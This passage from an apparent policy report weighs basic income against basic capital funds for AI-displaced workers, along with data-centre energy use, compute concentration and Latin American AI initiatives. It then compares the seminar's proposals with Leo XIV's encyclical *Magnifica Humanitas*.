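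With basic capital, the money comes from investments. A fund that pays out 4% a year needs $15 trillion, or $150,000 for every adult, to cover $600 billion a year. Norway's fund, the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world, holds about $1.8 trillion. Norway aims to spend only about 3% of its fund a year, and at that rate the country in the example would need $20 trillion.

No government has $15 trillion to spare, so a government would have to build the fund gradually. If it collects the same 10% tax and invests $600 billion every year at a return of 4% above inflation, the fund passes $15 trillion after 18 years. From then on, the fund can pay $500 a month without the tax. But a translator who loses her job in the third year gets nothing from it for another fifteen years or so.

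The two schemes also expose people to different risks. The table assumes that the basic income still depends on the wage tax and that the fund always pays out 4% of its value.

| | Basic income from a wage tax | Fund built with the same tax |
|---|---|---|
| First 18 years | $500 a month | Nothing |
| Afterwards | $500, as long as the tax continues | $500, without the tax |
| Shares and bonds fall by 30% | $500 | $350 |
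| Wages fall by a fifth | $400 | $500, or more if profits rise |

With a basic income, taxpayers carry the risk as long as the government keeps its promise, because it can raise the tax rate to keep the payment at $500. Recipients carry the risk with a fund, unless the government makes up the loss. Their risk is greater with individual accounts, because a person who needs the money during a crash has to sell at a low price, while a common fund can spread the loss over many years.

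If AI lowers wages and raises profits, as people fear, a wage tax will bring in less just when more people need help, while a fund that owns shares will earn more. This protects people only if the fund owns shares in the companies that profit. If the gains go to privately held or foreign firms and the fund holds only shares listed at home, it will miss most of them.

A government could also combine the two by spending half the tax on payments of $250 a month and investing the rest. After 18 years the fund would cover $250 a month by itself, so the government could halve the tax and still pay everyone $500. The translator would get help at once, but only half as much.

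### The case for capital

The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, argued for wider ownership at the seminar, according to its *Pope Leo* (2026). Its founders, Berggruen and Gardels, prefer basic capital to a basic income because they think the latter leaves the cause of inequality in place.

Berggruen and Gardels rely on the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that inequality rises when the return on capital, r, is greater than economic growth, g. If wealth earns 5% a year and its owners reinvest everything, it more than quadruples in 30 years. An economy growing at 2% expands by about 80% in that time. Since the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of the country's shares, Berggruen and Gardels want more people to receive the return on capital. They call this "pre-distribution", because people own part of the wealth before anyone earns the income from it.

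Their argument holds against a basic income funded by a wage tax, but it is much weaker against one funded by a tax on investment returns. A 60% tax would cut a 5% return to 2%, the growth rate in the example. Rich people also spend some of their returns, so their wealth grows more slowly than the simple calculation implies.

Some supporters of basic income dislike taxes too. In the World Economic Forum's *A 'simple policy' to make a universal basic income a reality* (2016), the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis argued that a government can't justify taxing Jill to pay Jack, and that the money should come from returns on capital. But somebody has to provide the capital first. In the example above, Jill pays the same tax to build a fund as she would to support Jack directly, but she can stop after 18 years.

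Berggruen and Gardels suggest a "data dividend", a tax on companies that make money from the public's data. California's governor asked for a plan in 2019, and consultants modelled a 1% tax on what large companies earned in the state from activities such as targeted advertising. Based on 2021 figures, the tax would have raised $434 million a year, or about $14 for each adult Californian. The tax base would be larger now, and the state could set a higher rate, but Berggruen and Gardels admit that companies might leave if only California imposed the tax.

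Companies could instead give the fund shares. If AI companies worth a combined $10 trillion gave it a tenth of their shares, a 4% annual payout would provide $400 to each of 100 million adults, which would be a useful start but far less than $6,000.

The largest existing funds outside the oil states depend on wages. Australia has required employers to pay into workers' retirement accounts since 1992, and the accounts now hold nearly 4.2 trillion Australian dollars, more than the country produces in a year. This is good evidence that compulsory saving can build great wealth in a few decades. But saving through wages doesn't help someone who never finds a job, which is why Berggruen and Gardels want a fund that doesn't depend on employment.

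Voluntary schemes have a similar weakness. Nearly 25 million people have joined a Japanese plan that lets them invest without paying tax on the gains, but tax relief is worth most to people with money to invest. Berggruen and Gardels cite a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 in savings, and conclude that governments would have to provide the initial money.

### Leo XIII on ownership

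Supporters of basic capital can cite *Rerum Novarum* as a precedent. In *How Pope Leo XIV Can Address Distributive Justice*, Gardels quotes Leo XIII's statement that the law should "induce as many as possible of the people to become owners". Leo XIII reasoned that a worker with a good enough wage could support a family, live thriftily and save a little. If the law then made it easier to buy land, he argued, workers would own more of the country's property and the gap between rich and poor would narrow.

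Gardels sees basic capital as Leo XIII's policy of wider property ownership, adapted to an age in which wealth comes from intelligent machines. Leo XIII expected workers to buy property with savings from their wages. If AI keeps wages low, workers will have nothing to save, so the state has to provide the property. Leo XIII also warned that wider ownership would bring its benefits only if the state didn't drain people's means through excessive taxation. This raises a difficulty for basic capital, because its fund needs 18 years of new taxes.

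Leo XIII also set a high standard for ownership. In the Vatican's text of *Rerum Novarum*, land that a worker has bought with savings should be "as completely at his full disposal" as wages are. By that standard, citizens don't own a national fund that sends them a yearly payment, because they can't sell their share or leave it to their children. An account in a person's own name is closer to what he meant.

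However, an unrestricted right to sell can concentrate ownership. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people quickly sold theirs for very little, which helped a small group of investors gain control of large parts of the economy. A government that wants ownership to remain widespread may therefore have to restrict sales, which gives owners less freedom than Leo XIII wanted.

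Basic capital can spread the income from AI without spreading much power over it. The owner of a small field in 1891 decided what to plant, but someone with $2,000 in a stock-market fund has no real say in what the companies do, because the fund's managers usually cast the votes.

### Accounts for children

The United States began a small version of basic capital with the Trump Accounts, which Congress created in July 2025. The government deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028, though Berggruen and Gardels describe the deposit as going to every citizen under eight. The money goes into American shares, and the child can't withdraw it before the age of 18. Families can add up to $5,000 a year.

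If the shares grow by 5% a year above inflation, $1,000 becomes about $2,400 after 18 years. A 4% payout would then bring in $96 a year. The deposit alone would take more than a century to reach the $150,000 that each adult needs in the earlier example. But if a family adds $5,000 every year, the child has about $143,000 at 18. So although every eligible child gets the same deposit, the scheme most helps children whose parents already have money.

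California takes a narrower approach, putting up to $1,500 into college accounts for low-income pupils in their first year at state schools. Germany planned to start paying €10 a month in 2026 into pension accounts for children aged 6 to 17, or €1,440 over twelve years. These payments are also small, but California's go to the children whose families are least likely to save.

Britain has a longer record, having opened Child Trust Funds for children born between 2002 and early 2011 before ending the scheme to save money. Berggruen and Gardels call it a clear success because its 6.3 million accounts were worth £9 billion in 2023 and the government had put in only £2 billion. Some of the difference came from market growth and some from families' own deposits, so the total doesn't measure what the poorest children gained. The average account held about £1,400, and hundreds of thousands of young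 adults haven't claimed theirs, often because they don't know the account exists.

Advisers to the Trump Account programme have discussed lending the $1,000 instead of giving it, which would save the government money mainly by moving the risk to the child. If the loan were interest-free and the investment grew 5% a year, the child would repay $1,000 at 18 and keep about $1,400. Congress had earlier considered charging the interest rate on government bonds. At 4% interest, the child would owe about $2,030 and keep less than $400, and would end up in debt if shares did badly.

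### What people do with free money

The title of AEI's *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026), an article from a conservative think tank, sums up a common fear about basic income. The best American test of that fear is an experiment by OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped fund. From 2020 to 2023 it gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The researchers chose at random who got the larger payment.

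The recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut back by about as much. Excluding the payments, the recipients' income was roughly $1,500 to $2,000 a year lower, so they kept most of the gain. They spent much of the extra time on leisure. The researchers found no improvement in job quality, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped a financial cushion would let people hold out for better jobs. A separate study of the participants found less stress and better mental health in the first year, but the improvement was gone by the second.

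This evidence suggests that a basic income reduces work somewhat, and that cash by itself doesn't transform people's lives. It doesn't support the view that people stop working when they get free money. However, the participants knew the payments would end after three years. A permanent payment might lead more people to give up a job, or make it safer to spend years training for a new one.

Whether financial gains last after payments stop is a largely unanswered question, according to the September 2026 newsletter of the UBI piloters network (2026), which introduced a randomised study of recipients 18 months after a programme ended. Older results also need care. In *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments*, Dolan (2026) reports that a re-analysis with newly digitised records overturns the accepted view of how guaranteed cash affected work hours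 and divorce in those trials.

The best evidence on permanent payments to nearly everyone comes from Alaska. The state invests part of its oil income in the Alaska Permanent Fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, often between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of similar states. They found that the dividend had no clear effect on the share of people with jobs but raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that spending the dividend locally creates jobs, which offsets any fall in people's willingness to work. A payment of $6,000 could have a larger effect.

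Alaska also shows that politicians can still change the payments from a fund. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court later ruled that politicians may decide the amount each year. Recipients had no property right to the dividend, even though it was a popular tradition.

Results from poorer countries are more encouraging. An analysis of 72 cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries found benefits on ten of thirteen outcomes, including income, school enrolment and the amount people worked, according to a summary reproduced by Knight (2026) in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*.

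Cash can increase work where people lack the money to start a business. The charity GiveDirectly is paying up to 230,000 adults in Malawi about $700 each, roughly the country's annual economic output per person. Knight (2026) reports in *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* that residents of one village have bought sewing machines and opened a food stall. The economist Dennis Egger finds that each dollar from GiveDirectly's programmes generates about $2.50 of local economic activity over 30 months, while prices rise only slightly. But that money comes from donors elsewhere. A government that funds payments by taxing people in the same economy takes away some of the spending it adds, so it can't expect the same effect.

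American trials have the same limit. The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 guaranteed-income pilots in 40 states and the District of Columbia over the past decade. Each pilot pays a small group with outside funds, so another fifty wouldn't show how taxpayers, landlords and employers would respond if everyone received the money.

### Acemoglu's alternative

Acemoglu thinks letting AI replace workers and compensating them afterwards is a mistake. He argues that four decades of digital automation have concentrated gains at the top, removed many middle-skilled jobs and produced disappointing productivity growth. Redistribution didn't keep up, and he sees little reason to expect it to do better when fewer people control a more powerful technology.

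Acemoglu's case is strongest for poorer countries. If an American company replaces its call centre in Manila with software, an American basic income gives the Filipino workers nothing, and their government can't easily tax the profits. He argues that for billions of people a decent job is the only reliable way out of poverty.

He wants AI that helps electricians find faults, nurses interpret symptoms and teachers adapt lessons to each pupil. He also argues on technical grounds that people learn from a few examples while AI finds patterns in enormous amounts of data, so making AI imitate people wastes the strengths of both. This argument has weakened as AI has begun to produce original work in fields such as mathematics. His concern about wages doesn't depend on it, since AI competes more strongly with workers the better it imitates them.

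Helpful tools can still eliminate jobs. Suppose 100 electricians each finish four repairs a day, and an AI tool lets them finish six. If customers still want 400 repairs a day, 67 electricians can do them all. If lower prices lead customers to order 600 a day, all 100 keep their jobs. The effect on jobs depends on demand as well as on the tool's design, and governments can't know it in advance.

Governments can stop favouring the replacement of workers. Acemoglu and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and software and equipment at about 5%. That gap means a clinic may save money by replacing a receptionist with software, even if the software costs more before tax and patients dislike it. Narrowing the gap wouldn't require officials to judge which inventions are good for workers. Acemoglu's essay also favours enforcing competition law and public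 investment in AI that supports people, which would require such judgements.

### Growth and retraining

ITIF rejects the idea that AI will leave people without work. It accuses the pope's encyclical of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the assumption that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. When buildings installed self-service lifts, operators lost their jobs, but lower costs left people with more money to spend on other things, and producing those things required workers. On this view, rules that protect existing jobs also block the growth that pays for higher wages.

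The think tank ITIF argues that incomes could rise by 500% without people running out of things to buy. To support those incomes on a 15-hour working week, productivity would have to rise by about 1,500%. That would take about 94 years at the long-run growth rate ITIF uses, 3% a year. AI might speed growth up, and at 10% a year it would take 29 years.

Even if there is always more work, it may not pay well. If software can translate a page for a cent, a human translator can't charge much more for the same quality. She may find another job, but her new wage depends on how many people AI has pushed into the same occupation. The history behind *Rerum Novarum* gives some reason for concern. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages caught up later, which supports ITIF's view of the long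 run, but many of the original factory workers had died by then.

ITIF agrees with the encyclical that people who lose their jobs need help and better retraining, but it objects when the pope recommends adopting AI more slowly in some cases. Retraining has a mixed record, however, and works best when people know which jobs to train for. After Chinese imports closed many American factories in the 2000s, some towns still had lower employment more than a decade later, even though the country as a whole kept growing.

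### Income and the dignity of work

Even if one of the payment schemes left nobody short of money, many Catholics would object that income can't replace work. In a passage that ITIF quotes, Leo XIV calls work "a fundamental good for the person" and not simply a means of earning. When people work, they use their freedom and creativity and contribute to others.

A classic study of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed, gives this objection some support. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that people there had far more free time but borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging. The villagers were also very poor, so it is hard to tell how much of their apathy came from losing work and how much from losing income.

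German data separate the two better. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found in 2014 that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. Their income and daily routine changed little, but nobody expected them to have a job any more. Part of the harm of unemployment therefore seems to come from not meeting the expectation to work, which might weaken if AI left many people without paid work.

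Defenders of basic income also reply that paid jobs aren't the only kind of work. A man who looks after his mother with dementia is working in every sense the pope describes, and a basic income would let him do it without going hungry. Pope Francis suggested in 2020 that it might be time to consider a "universal basic wage" for poor people in insecure work, so the Church's respect for work doesn't rule out such payments. The OpenResearch results give the defenders only limited support, because recipients spent much of their extra time on leisure. But most recipients also kept their jobs, so it's hard to argue that the money destroyed the dignity of their work.

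Basic capital has the same problem. Berggruen and Gardels complain that a basic income lacks the meaning and purpose that come with work, but so does a dividend. Owners may feel more pride than people who receive government payments. But if the dignity of work comes from doing something useful, neither group gets it from the money.

ITIF points out that some jobs are mainly unpleasant, such as rubbish collection, which wears out people's bodies. It says collectors who lose their jobs to self-driving trucks would probably move to safer work. That is plausible for a 25-year-old, but a collector who loses the job at 58 may never find another, and would be 76 before a fund started that year could pay $500 a month.

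## Computing power, energy and access for poorer countries

Sharing the money that AI makes, through a basic income or a national fund, could still leave a country dependent on foreign companies for the technology. The seminar's participants therefore wanted governments to end monopolies in AI markets and people everywhere to have fair access to computing power, internet connections and electricity. They also wanted data centres to use less energy, which partly conflicts with wider access because wider access will probably require more data centres.

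### Integral ecology

Pope Francis set out integral ecology, which treats environmental and social problems as one, in *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. These problems overlap partly because poor people often live closest to mines and polluted rivers and can least afford to move. Fixing one kind of problem can also cause the other. For example, a data centre that runs on solar power may still drain the wells of nearby farmers.

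The Vatican note on AI warns that the word "cloud" makes computing sound detached from the physical world, when it depends on machines, cables and energy. According to Tec de Monterrey, Paola Ricaurte, who studies the ethics of AI, told a forum days after the pope's encyclical came out that AI involves "extractivism" at every stage, from mining to data collection. The term fits metals better than data, because mining uses up a copper deposit but copying a poem doesn't remove the original, even if the poet loses income.

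Two Catholic environmental groups made a similar argument about places, saying in a joint statement quoted by National Catholic Reporter that communities already facing poverty and pollution are "shouldering the hidden environmental and social burdens" of new technologies. Under integral ecology, a government should count such burdens alongside the benefits, but the principle includes no method for weighing them. Someone would still have to decide, for example, whether it is acceptable to run a model that helps nurses in Lagos on gas turbines that pollute a poor neighbourhood in Tennessee.

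### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, makes the most widely used estimates of data centres' electricity use. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The agency expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030. Electricity use by data centres that specialise in AI grew faster, by 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030.

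The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Data centres used about 1.7% of that, and their share would reach about 3% in 2030. They accounted for roughly a twelfth of the growth in world electricity use in 2025, and most of the rest came from uses such as industry, air conditioning and electric cars. The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would still be only about 2% of the electricity sector's total.

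Local effects can be much larger. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024.

The forecasts are also uncertain. Besides its main forecast, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of the 2025 report, gave three others, which assumed faster growth, greater efficiency or more supply problems. These three ranged from about 700 to 1,700 TWh in 2035.

### Why efficiency may not lower the total

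Total energy use depends on how many tasks people give to AI and how much energy each takes. The IEA finds that energy per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If AI text answers replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Avoiding simple chatbot questions therefore saves very little energy.

But other tasks, such as making videos or running agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot 20 questions a day, and each uses one unit of energy. A year later each question uses a tenth of a unit, so the 20 questions use two units. But the accountant now also gives an agent one job a day, which takes 1,000 times as much energy as a question, or 100 units. Daily use has risen from 20 units to 102, although every task has become ten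 times more efficient.

In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar effect in Britain, where more efficient steam engines had made coal power cheaper and coal use had risen. This doesn't always happen. Efficient fridges save electricity because few people buy extra fridges when they cost less to run. The outcome depends on how much more of something people want when it gets cheaper, and there is little sign yet that people have all the AI they want.

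Shortages make energy savings even less likely in the next few years. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that its forecast for 2030 has barely changed, despite the AI boom, because developers are waiting for grid connections, transformers, gas turbines and memory chips. A company that can't get more electricity has a strong incentive to use all it has, so if it halves the energy per task, it will probably run twice as many tasks on the same connection.

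So a government that wants data centres to use less energy would have to cap their energy use or raise the price of energy. It may do better to target the harm that their energy use causes. A data centre that pays for new wind power in a windy region does less damage than a smaller one that burns gas beside a school. Developers in the United States are turning to on-site gas because connecting to the grid takes so long. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas could power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

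AI can also save energy elsewhere, by finding faults in a grid or tuning a cement kiln. The IEA estimates that such uses could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy use. That is nearly four times what data centres will use in 2030, but the estimate assumes that companies overcome barriers such as a lack of digital skills. The agency also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4%, which might cancel the saving.

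### Who pays for the grid

People who live near a data centre often worry about their electricity bills. Whether bills rise depends largely on spare capacity. Suppose a region's power stations and lines cost $100 million a year to maintain, and customers share that cost in proportion to the electricity they use. A new data centre is then expected to use 500 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year.

| | Yearly cost | Electricity sold | Cost per kilowatt-hour |
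|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $100 million | 1,000 GWh | 10 cents |
| It uses spare capacity | $100 million | 1,500 GWh | 6.7 cents |
| It needs new plants and lines | $180 million | 1,500 GWh | 12 cents |
| It needs them but uses only half of what it planned | $180 million | 1,250 GWh | 14.4 cents |

The last row describes a real risk, because data centres fill up with servers gradually and often ask for bigger grid connections than they need at first. To protect other customers, the IEA recommends special tariffs, which regulators can use to charge data centres for the new equipment even if they don't use it.

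Many American states have instead offered data centres money. Catholic World Report's *Pope’s AI warnings come as Americans grapple with data center expansions* reports that at least 28 states offer them tax incentives, and 14 of those also offer energy subsidies. A nurse in such a state may help pay for a data centre through both her taxes and her electricity bill. David Cloutier, a theologian at Notre Dame, told EWTN News, a Catholic news service, that resistance to data centres comes from a wider suspicion of AI and that they are a "tempting symbolic target". He may be right about the motive, but the subsidies give even people who like AI a good reason to object.

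### Who has the computing power

The United States, Europe and China have less than a third of the world's people but use about 85% of its data-centre electricity, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The most powerful machines are even more concentrated. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, who worked with the research group Epoch AI, estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and China about 15%. Companies owned roughly 80% of the total, up from 40% in 2019. The estimate is based on machines that make up perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares could be wrong, but nobody disputes that the United States leads.

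A country doesn't need its own data centres to use AI. A student in Lima can use a model that runs in Virginia. But a linguist in Lima who wants to train a model on Quechua needs many hours on specialised chips, and has to rent them in dollars. If Peru's tax office depends on a foreign model, the supplier could raise the price or withdraw the service. Fair access could mean meeting any of these needs, and their costs differ enormously.

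Equal ownership would require a great deal of energy. If the rest of the world had as much data centre electricity per person as the United States, Europe and China taken together, the world's data centres would use about 1,370 TWh a year, nearly three times as much as in 2025 and well above the forecast for 2030. The demand for fair access is therefore hard to reconcile with the demand for lower energy use, unless rich countries cut back a great deal.

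For many people, the main obstacle to using AI is a lack of internet access or electricity rather than a lack of chips. About 2.2 billion people had no internet access in 2025, and roughly 700 million had no electricity at home. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses as much electricity as 1.75 million households that each use 500 kilowatt-hours, a plausible amount for a poor family with lights, a phone and a small fridge. A government with too little electricity for both should usually connect the households. But a data centre can also help households, because a large customer that pays reliably makes it easier to borrow money for a new power station.

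Skills and laws matter as well. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites an International Monetary Fund index that rates countries' readiness for AI from 0 to 1. In 2023 the G7 countries averaged 0.72, and Latin America and the Caribbean averaged 0.43.

### Why the largest firms stay ahead

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. In 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had over 60% of the world market for cloud computing, the renting of computers over the internet. Several companies compete to make the best models, so "monopoly" is too strong a word for that market, though it comes closer to describing the market for chips.

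Larger companies have a cost advantage. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while a newcomer with 5 million has to recover $200 for a model of the same quality. The larger company can then charge less, attract more customers and spend more on its next model.

The sums involved keep most newcomers out. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. Five of them now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production. The agency also expects a shortage of memory for AI chips to continue until at least the end of 2027. Suppliers tend to serve their biggest customers first in a shortage.

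Investment also ties cloud companies to AI developers. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition authority, described how Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. The deals required the developers to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. A cloud company can therefore gain both a stake in a leading developer and a large customer through the same investment, but smaller cloud companies can't afford such deals.

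Besides prices, the worry is about who controls AI. Acemoglu argues that technology isn't neutral, and that AI takes on the values and interests of those who finance and regulate it. In a June 2024 speech, Pope Francis raised the question of how to limit "the monopolizing power of a few" (Vatican 2024). The universal destination of goods gives Catholics one reason to want such a limit. People make chips, but data centres also take land, water and electricity that others could use, and companies train models on text that millions of people wrote. This supports a duty to the people who could have used those resources and to those who wrote the text. It gives weaker support to the claim that a country has a right to computers that someone else built abroad.

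### The case for scale

Large developers can reply that AI would be worse and more expensive without them. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to computing power raised to the power of −0.05. On that estimate, an eightfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about 10%. Small improvements in this measure can bring large gains in what a model can do, so they can be worth paying for. If the same computers had been split equally among ten companies, those companies would probably have taken longer to reach today's models.

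Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of answers at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. A teacher in Honduras can now use, for free, AI that the richest company in the world couldn't buy ten years ago. Large data centres also waste less energy than small ones. An average data centre uses about 0.56 kilowatt-hours on cooling and other overheads for every kilowatt-hour of computing, while Google reports 0.09. Splitting the same work among many small sites could raise total energy use by more than 40%.

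This argument supports building large machines much more strongly than it supports letting a few firms own them. Prices fell while developers were competing hard and some companies were giving models away. Investors have also covered many of the developers' losses, and they will want their money back. Kaplan's result can even encourage a country with few computers, because a developer with an eighth of the leader's computing power would have a prediction error only about 11% higher.

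Countries can share large machines as well. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to 25 states, most of which could not have built its accelerator alone. But the largest technology companies will invest several hundred times CERN's yearly budget in 2026, so a CERN for AI would need far more money than governments have ever put into a shared laboratory.

### Competition law, public computers and open models

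Competition law works best against firms that use power in one market to win another. In September 2025 an American court barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or AI app, Gemini. From January 2027 the EU will ban cloud companies from charging customers who switch to a rival. This should help, for example, a hospital that has stored years of scans with one provider and would otherwise have to pay to move them.

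These measures do less for poorer countries. Peru's competition authority can't order a Taiwanese factory to make more chips, and a court in Washington has no duty to consider Peru's interests. More competition could also speed up the AI arms race that the seminar wanted to halt, because a firm with many close rivals has more to lose by pausing. A regulator would find it easier to inspect three developers than thirty. The participants wanted both a slower race and an open market, which are hard to achieve together unless binding safety rules cover every developer of powerful models.

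Public computing lets researchers and small firms get computing power without waiting for the market to change. India's government has gathered more than 38,000 AI chips and rents them out at a subsidised price of less than a dollar an hour. That is enough chips for a university to train a useful medical or language model, but it is about a fifth as many as Elon Musk's company xAI had in its Memphis supercomputer, Colossus, in early 2025, and a leading developer would now want many more.

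Béliz wants Latin America to have a sovereign fund for AI so that the region can be more than a supplier of resources, according to Fundación Pablo VI. Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 per chip including the surrounding infrastructure. At that price, a $1 billion fund could buy about 29,000 chips. The largest technology companies spend that much in about half a day. Such a fund would be too small to compete with them, but it could serve scientists whom the market ignores.

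Open-weight models may be the cheapest remedy. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and adapt it. A ministry in Ecuador could use one without sending citizens' records abroad, and it would keep working if the developer went bankrupt. The best open models, which are mostly Chinese, trail the leading closed ones by only months.

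But the ministry would still need chips and engineers, and it would depend on a foreign company to publish the next version. Open weights are also a safety problem, because users can remove a model's safeguards. A developer that finds its closed model helps people attack computer systems can withdraw it, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have copied. Governments that favour open models for the sake of fairness will eventually have to decide which ones are too dangerous to publish.

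### A network for Latin America

The seminar led to one new institution, the Latin American AI Network for Integral Human Development. Notre Dame Law School describes it as an effort across institutions to encourage collaboration on AI development. Its members are to meet, exchange knowledge and encourage wide participation in the region. The announcement did not name the members, a budget or a first project, and there seems to be no public record of the network's work since October 2025. It may have met privately, but there is no good evidence yet that it has changed anything.

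The seminar's Catholic network would also have to offer something that other groups working on AI don't. SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* reports that more than 20 countries agreed at a ministerial summit in June 2026, with support from UNESCO and a development bank, to set up a regional group of specialists on disinformation and AI. Because governments agreed to create it, that group has an official audience that the seminar's network lacks. The Latin American bishops' council, CELAM, has a working group of academics on new technology, which contributed to the council's document on AI and integral human development.

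Two other projects suggest what that could be. Béliz coordinated a 400-page atlas of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean, published in 2025 by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and Siglo XXI. It compares countries' starting points, describes successful projects and explores possible futures, according to UNDP's *The Atlas of AI*. Vilas Díaz Colodrero (2026), in *Reseña bibliográfica*, calls it an essential work of reference. Although the network didn't produce it, the atlas shows that Béliz, one of the seminar's organisers, can complete such a project.

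The Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index measures each country's infrastructure, talent, research, adoption and governance. According to RedCLARA's *Collaboration Could Be the Latin American Model for Artificial Intelligence*, it has grown from 12 countries to 19. The third edition, ECLAC's *ILIA 2025* (2025), includes a report on data centres and sustainability in the region. A minister in Uruguay with an offer from a data centre company could use work like this to find out what Chile charged for water or what Brazil demanded in return. A government that negotiates alone will often lack this knowledge, which scholars can supply cheaply.

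### Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT shows what it takes to go from studying AI to building it. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence, CENIA, led the project with universities, libraries and public bodies from across the region, and launched the model in February 2026. Its developers wanted the model to reflect Latin American history, law and ways of speaking, because the largest models are trained mostly on English text. They collected more than eight terabytes of data from partners in several countries.

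Press coverage of the launch put the cost at about $550,000, which is very little for a language model. The team could spend so little because it reportedly adapted Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and rented computers from Amazon. The project was meant to make the region more independent, but it relied on two of the largest American technology companies. That was a sensible use of the money, but it leaves the region dependent on others for chips and for the original model.

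It is also doubtful that many people will choose Latam-GPT over the leading chatbots, most of which write excellent Spanish and Portuguese. The data collected for it may be more valuable than the model. If a library in Paraguay digitises its court records, any later developer, including one with far better computers, can train on them with the library's permission. The engineers who worked on the project can also judge a foreign supplier's claims better than officials who have only read about AI.

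A network of scholars has no chips or electricity to share, and it can't make a library open its archives. But it could help Latin America in ways that the index and the atlas don't. It could help a project like Latam-GPT with questions that engineers tend to leave until late, such as whether an indigenous community agreed to the use of its stories and who profits if a company builds a product from them. It could also persuade Catholic universities, which are among the largest in several of the region's countries, to contribute archives, students and money.

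## What became of the proposals

Carozza, one of the seminar's organisers, thought the world already had plenty of statements on AI. He told Turner that each new one seemed to start "from ground zero", and that even within the Church many people were commenting separately. He considered his own group's contribution valuable, but he was waiting for the pope to issue a "unified judgment" that would bring these separate comments together. Leo XIV published a statement seven months after the seminar.

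### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, and presented it on 25 May. It has about 42,300 words, by the Council on Foreign Relations' count, and 245 paragraphs, divided into an introduction and five chapters, according to the Catholic Herald's *Pope invokes justice to combat ‘anti-human vision’ in AI encyclical*. Nearly the first half explains the Church's social teaching, according to the American bishops' news report *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love* (USCCB).

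Leo XIV presented his encyclical himself, a task popes usually leave to others. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, also spoke. In a clip broadcast in Science Friday's *Pope Leo’s encyclical on AI, and the Vatican science advisors* (2026), Olah said that the character of an AI system, and how it ought to interact with the world, are questions for religion, philosophy and society at large. Leo XIV makes this point more sharply in paragraph 107, arguing that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide what counts as moral. Anthropic still decides what counts as moral for its own models, so the two men's agreement hasn't changed much yet.

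The encyclical's main argument starts from the claim that technology is never neutral, because it takes on the characteristics of the people who design, finance, regulate and use it. AI systems can outperform people at many tasks, but Leo XIV holds that they don't understand what they produce and have no conscience, so people have to decide what AI is for. He contrasts the biblical Tower of Babel, whose builders followed a single plan in pursuit of power, with the rebuilding of Jerusalem's ruined walls, in which each family rebuilt a section. He wants people to develop AI in the second way, with many groups sharing the responsibility.

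The table compares the proposals on record from the seminar with the encyclical, using the paragraph numbers in the Holy See's text.

| Seminar's proposal | What Leo XIV does with it | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep final authority over AI | Adopts it, with a stricter rule for irreversible decisions | 97, 105, 198–200 |
| Halt the AI arms race | Adopts it | 110, 197, 200 |
| Create one global framework with binding rules and enforcement | Softens it | 200, 225–226 |
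| Governments, employers, workers and scientists cooperate on AI at work | Adopts it and adds duties for employers | 155–156 |
| Pay a universal basic income and create universal basic capital | Leaves both out | 149, 153, 162–164 |
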